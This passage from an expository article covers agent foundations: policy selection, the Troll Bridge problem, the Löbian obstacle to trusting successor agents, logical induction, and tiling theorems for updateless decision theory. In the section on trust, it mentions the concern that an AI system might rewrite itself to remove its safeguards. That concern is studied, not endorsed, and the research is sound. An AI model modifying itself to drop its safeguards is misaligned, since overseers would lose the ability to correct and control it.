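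A proof-searching agent can fail in the same way. Once it has calculated that the box is empty, it can prove that taking one box implies getting nothing and that taking both implies getting $1,000. Both statements are correct for this box, but the box is empty because the agent uses the prediction this way.

The proposed solution is to choose a policy before using the prediction. Here a policy assigns an action to each prediction the agent might discover, so there are four:

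| Policy | Accurate prediction | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the prediction | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the prediction | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor predicts | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | None | $1,001,000 or $0 |

If the predictor is accurate, always taking one box is the only policy that guarantees $1 million. The agent can choose this policy with a short argument that the predictor can also follow. It may then simulate the predictor, as long as it still takes one box whatever it learns. An agent that simulates the predictor and gets less than $1 million loses money because of how it uses the prediction. The problem does not unfairly punish it for its computing power, since an agent with the same power gets $1 million if it sticks to this policy.

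A remaining difficulty with policy selection, the subject of abramdemski's LessWrong post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is when to choose the policy. If the agent thinks for too long, it may work out the prediction before choosing, or use an argument that the predictor cannot follow. If it chooses too early, it may commit before it understands the situation. For example, it might decide always to take one box, then discover that the predictor had only tossed a coin, and so give up $1,000 for nothing. One compromise is to let the part of the agent that chooses policies keep learning, but more slowly than the rest. The agent can then eventually abandon a bad policy, but other agents can rely on the policy only until the agent abandons it.

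## Whether an agent can trust its own conclusions

An agent that commits to a policy has to expect its later reasoning to carry the policy out properly. An agent that acts only on proof has difficulty justifying this expectation, because a consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency. Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, turns this limitation into a decision problem.

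An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses while its logic is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, which is worth −10. The agent reasons in Peano Arithmetic, which most people believe is consistent. If they are right, crossing is safe.

Like the agent in cousin_it's post, this agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility. Staying is certain to bring 0, so we can simplify its rule:

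```
search for a proof of "if the agent crosses, it gets 10"
if there is one, cross
otherwise, stay
```

Suppose that the agent can search through proofs of every length. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if there is a proof that crossing gets it 10. Since it cannot get both 10 and −10, this proof and the proof of B together show that it does not cross.
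3. The system can also check the proof that the agent found and follow the agent's code, so it proves that the agent crosses.
4. The system has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if B is provable, then B is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves B by Löb's theorem.
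6. If the system also proved that crossing gets the agent 10, it would be inconsistent, by steps 2 and 3. So if it is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent stays.

Demski's original version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The version above avoids the problem by applying the theorem without that assumption.

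### Whether the agent reasons badly

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse, when it should arguably be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. He does not object to its refusal to cross, since an agent that needs proof cannot prove that this bridge is safe. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a similar problem without the troll, in which one action yields 10 if Peano Arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the other yields 5. The paper argues that we should trust our intuition that getting 0 is not a real consequence of the first action.

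A commenter on Demski's essay thought the reasoning sounded sane when reworded. In the commenter's version, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will collapse. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect a collapse. Another commenter accepted this reasoning for an observer, but not for the agent while it is deciding what to do.

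Demski compares the agent to a chess player who can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would play the remaining moves badly, so she rejects the winning move. After some debate, Demski conceded that a move that looks foolish can be evidence that a player's next moves will be foolish too. He still thought it absurd to reason this way if the move looks foolish only because the player expects to play badly after it.

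He also compares the problem to the smoking lesion. The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion because it would both make the agent cross and cause the disaster. On this view, the agent makes the same mistake as someone who gives up smoking to avoid evidence of a lesion. Defenders of proof-based decisions reply that it makes perfect sense for this agent to treat its action as settling whether its logic is consistent. Demski considers this the crux of the dispute.

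An agent that can weigh risks is harder to defend. Suppose an agent gives probability 0 to everything its logic refutes. It follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it is certain that it will not. Otherwise, it crosses only if crossing has a higher expected utility than staying. The troll now destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent gives this a probability of q, crossing should be worth

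10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

This is positive whenever q is below 1/2, so the agent should cross unless it has serious doubts about its logic. But suppose B is provable. The agent then values crossing at −10, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll destroys the bridge. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing would end badly and stays, whatever the value of q. It would stay even if it would lose only 0.000001 from a collapse.

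Before this agent finds the proof, the troll's rule gives it no reason to expect a collapse. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, but here it makes the harmful proof possible. Random exploration does not help either if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski grants that the argument depends on details such as how the agent breaks ties, but he thinks one could usually adjust the troll to match.

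### An agent that cannot find the proof

The argument assumes that if B is provable, the agent values crossing at −10. An agent with limited time might not have found the proof. It could then cross because it thought the odds were good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A commenter argued that such an agent escapes the problem. If "provable" means provable in Peano Arithmetic, a proof may exist that the agent never finds. If it means that the agent's search can find a proof, the search covers only finitely many statements, and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply.

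Demski accepted that "provable" has to have the second meaning here, but replied that Andrew Critch had proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. This version needs further assumptions, because a limited search may miss the relevant proof. The objection therefore holds for agents that search too little or in the wrong places, but it does not show that a more thorough agent would be safe.

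Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking when it saw that a line of reasoning was dangerous. Demski answered that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. It would also need a good rule for when to stop, and finding one is an unsolved problem. If it wrongly classified a useful line of reasoning as dangerous, it could not discover the mistake.

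Demski would let the agent learn from experience what its actions lead to, even where this conflicts with what it can prove. After crossing many similar bridges safely, it would expect to cross this one safely too. The drawback is that the agent's expectations about an action no longer have to agree with everything it can deduce about that action.

### Approving a copy that uses the same logic

The trading program faces a related difficulty if it wants a copy to trade on its behalf. Suppose the program signs a contract only if it can prove the contract is safe, and the copy follows the same rule. Letting the copy trade alone means approving decisions the program has not seen. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that build or become their own successors.

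According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent that reasons deductively can trust a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. For the trading program, this means proving the following for every contract c:

If the copy's system proves "c is safe", then c is safe.

To trust its copy's judgment of contracts in general, a program must prove that any contract c is safe if the copy proves it safe. If both use the same proof system, this statement has the form □P → P, where P is "c is safe" and □P means that the system proves P. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves "c is safe" for every c, including contracts for ships that have already sunk. A program whose system proves only truths therefore cannot give its copy this general approval. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

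The program can approve a copy that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano Arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. A program that uses T₃ can prove that a successor using T₂ will reach only true conclusions. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last successor can approve only programs that use systems weaker than Peano Arithmetic. Starting with T₁₀₀ would allow more successors, but each would still have to use a weaker system than the one before.

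### Why assuming one's own consistency does not help

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows why the program cannot take its own consistency as an axiom without becoming inconsistent. For a system T of the usual kind, there is a sentence G equivalent to "T does not prove G". Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that T cannot prove G if T is consistent. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G". If T also proved its own consistency, it could prove that it does not prove G. That statement is equivalent to G, so T would have proved G and would be inconsistent.

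Suppose the program adds the axiom "this system, including this axiom, is consistent". The axiom can refer to the system that contains it for much the same reason that a program can contain a complete description of itself. The new system proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. It therefore proves every statement, including that every contract is safe, and the program signs them all.

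If the program instead adds only the axiom that its old system is consistent, it then relies on the new system, and a copy that also uses the new system is as hard to approve as before. The same problem arises if the program acts whenever it can prove "if my logic is consistent, this contract is safe", because this is equivalent to reasoning in the old system with the extra axiom. The axiom would get an agent past a troll that checked only Peano Arithmetic, but not past one that checked whatever logic the agent used.

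### Learning to trust one's own credences

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent could therefore have high confidence in its own reasoning without proving that the reasoning is sound. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for a reasoner that, unlike a standard Bayesian agent, gradually works out the logical consequences of what it knows.

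Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns credences to logical sentences, including sentences about long computations and about its own credences. It revises these credences every day while a slower process keeps producing proofs. Each credence is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the reasoner has no efficient way to predict late digits of π, it learns to assign a credence of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is 7. If it kept assigning 30%, a trader could keep selling it shares for 30 cents that were worth 10 cents on average.

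Write Pₙ(φ) for the reasoner's credence in the sentence φ on day n, and ≈ₙ for a difference that approaches zero as n grows. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, the reasoner satisfies

Pₙ("no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction") ≈ₙ 1

as long as its logic is in fact consistent. It comes to trust its logic much as people do, by experience, without ever proving it consistent. A reasoner that trusted every logic until it saw a contradiction would also satisfy this formula. But a logical inductor can also learn to distrust an inconsistent logic long before anyone finds a contradiction in it. Its credence that its own logic is consistent for proofs of every length never settles at 1. It approaches some value strictly between 0 and 1.

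The result on self-knowledge concerns a sentence φₙ that the reasoner considers on day n, where a program can write out the successive sentences efficiently. Choose two bounds, a and b, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero. Then there is a number εₙ, which also approaches zero, such that

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ

If the credence lies outside the bounds by more than the margin, the reasoner gives the quoted claim a credence below εₙ. So on any late enough day when its credence that a calculation will output 1 is 0.6, it will be almost certain that this credence is between 0.55 and 0.65, though it may remain unsure about the later decimal places.

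This imprecision allows the reasoner to handle a sentence such as "my credence in this sentence today is below 0.5". Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 0.5, since the sentence would be true, and by selling if the price were clearly above 0.5, since it would be false. The price therefore approaches 0.5, and the reasoner remains unsure which side of 0.5 the price is on. A reflective oracle avoids the same paradox by randomizing.

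Self-trust concerns the credence that the reasoner will have on a later day, f(n). Write Eₙ for its expectations on day n. Its present credence approaches the average it expects for its later one:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ(P at day f(n) of φₙ)

This resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. A stronger result is that learning of a high later credence would make the reasoner confident now. Roughly, for any threshold p,

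Pₙ(φₙ | the later credence in φₙ is above p) is at least p

up to an error that approaches zero. This is close to the condition that Dorst and colleagues call total trust, applied to the reasoner's own future self.

The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Let I be 0 if the later credence is at most p, and 1 if it exceeds p by a small margin or more, rising steadily in between. Let V be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

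Eₙ(V × I) is at least p × Eₙ(I)

again up to an error that approaches zero. Dividing both sides by Eₙ(I) gives the rough version. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

A sharp threshold would fail if φₙ were the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be at most p". If the later credence is above p, the sentence is false, so learning this should reduce the reasoner's credence to 0, but the rough version would require a credence of at least p. The gradual threshold avoids this conflict because the later credence approaches p, so I is close to 0.

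The results on self-knowledge and self-trust hold only in the limit, so the reasoner could be badly wrong about itself for any finite number of days without contradicting them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees about how quickly it improves are poor, and they consider the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. The trading program could not use these theorems to decide whether to trust the credence it will have on Friday.

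An agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions also fails the troll bridge problem. According to *Troll Bridge*, if such an agent sometimes explores, it may cross safely and collect its 10 for a long time, but it eventually finds the proof that crossing is bad and stops crossing. Demski reports this result without including its proof.

### When an agent leaves its decision procedure alone

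An agent has to trust the choices of a copy or future self, as well as its credences, before letting it act freely. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. The paper looks for the conditions under which a decision procedure tiles. Its motivation is AI safety, since an AI system with good safeguards might choose to remove them if it had a motive to do so.

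Neither causal nor evidential decision theory tiles in general. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that follows either theory will refuse to pay once it knows the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so the agent would like to rewrite itself then to pay on heads.

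Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has no such problem. Its agents judge an action by asking what they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Let u be utility, let o be the observation the agent has made, and let E be its expectation before any observations. In Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses

the action a that maximizes E(u | the agent responds to o with a)

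In a later version, UDT 1.1, it chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation.

UDT 1.1 tiles if utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent has to do some of its thinking later, so it needs to trust choices it cannot yet predict.

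A UDT 1.0 agent makes each choice separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with no memory of the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for mixing them. If it believes it will probably press red the other time, it presses red. It might then prefer to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. The simplest remedy is to assume that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions looks at least as good too. UDT 1.0 then tiles, but this amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

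Their main theorem tries to derive the agent's trust from its knowledge of how it decides. Suppose that the trading program can rewrite itself today to fix how it will respond to an offer on Friday. The theorem has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires in this example |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | The rewrite changes only the response on Friday, and that response is not itself a rewrite. |
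| Fine-grained fairness | The program expects the same utility from rewriting itself as from only appearing to do so, given that it will respond in the same way on Friday. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The program expects at least as much from "whatever response is best on Friday", taken together with today's action, as from the best specific response it can name. |
| Action coordination | The program is certain that the response that looks best on Friday by itself also fits best with a good action today. |
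| Knowledge of decision procedure | The program is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Friday, though it need not know what it will choose. |

The proof compares the rewrite with doing nothing of the kind.

1. By fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as an outwardly identical action today, given that the program will make the specified response on Friday.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and any response on Friday.
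3. By faith in joint argmax, that combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action today, given that Friday's response will be the best one, whatever it is.
4. By action coordination, the best response in combination is the one that UDT 1.0 will select on Friday.
5. The program already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, so assuming this adds nothing. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action today.

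The program does not have to prove that its later conclusions will be true, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. But the third step relies on a strong assumption. Suppose the program can see today that signing on Friday would be worth $30 and refusing would lose $20, but it thinks there is a 20% chance that its calculation on Friday will recommend refusing. It then expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = $20 from leaving the choice until Friday, so it would rather rewrite itself today to sign. Faith in joint argmax rules out this kind of doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the condition to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

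The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for rewriting itself, so the program might be indifferent and do so anyway. A program can meet the theorem's conditions with mistaken beliefs about the ship, because the conditions concern what it expects of its own choices and don't require those expectations to be right.

Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches. The main proof uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which an ordinary probability distribution cannot always handle without contradiction. An existing framework for such self-reference would improve the proof, but no program could implement that framework in practice. They think the limit on self-modification could be much weaker, although an agent that learns from experience could never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

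Demski and colleagues would like to extend the theorem to agents that resemble logical inductors, but so far they have only conjectures. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early credences can be almost arbitrary, so committing to what it would have wanted at the start may be a bad idea. Another is that an updateless agent has to consider what it might come to believe, but a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current credences is far longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns a credence. Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that addresses the second difficulty, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that further constraints would make a tiling theorem possible.

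A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the condition about Friday's choice. It allows the program's expectation to fall short of the best specific response by ε, and shows that the program then values a rewrite at most ε more than the best ordinary action. This is easy to check because the shortfall enters at the third step and the later steps don't change it. In the example above, ε would be $10.

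The follow-up also argues that if the agent faces such decisions repeatedly and learns from the results, its average shortfall approaches zero. This argument needs the stronger assumptions that the agent's estimates of its rewards become accurate and, in the basic version, that what it expects to do in response to one observation is independent of what it does in response to another. The follow-up proposes dropping the independence condition either by accepting a policy that may not be the best overall or by requiring the agent to explore. The guarantee applies only to the average over an unlimited number of decisions, so the trading program could still have a good reason to rewrite itself before any particular Friday.
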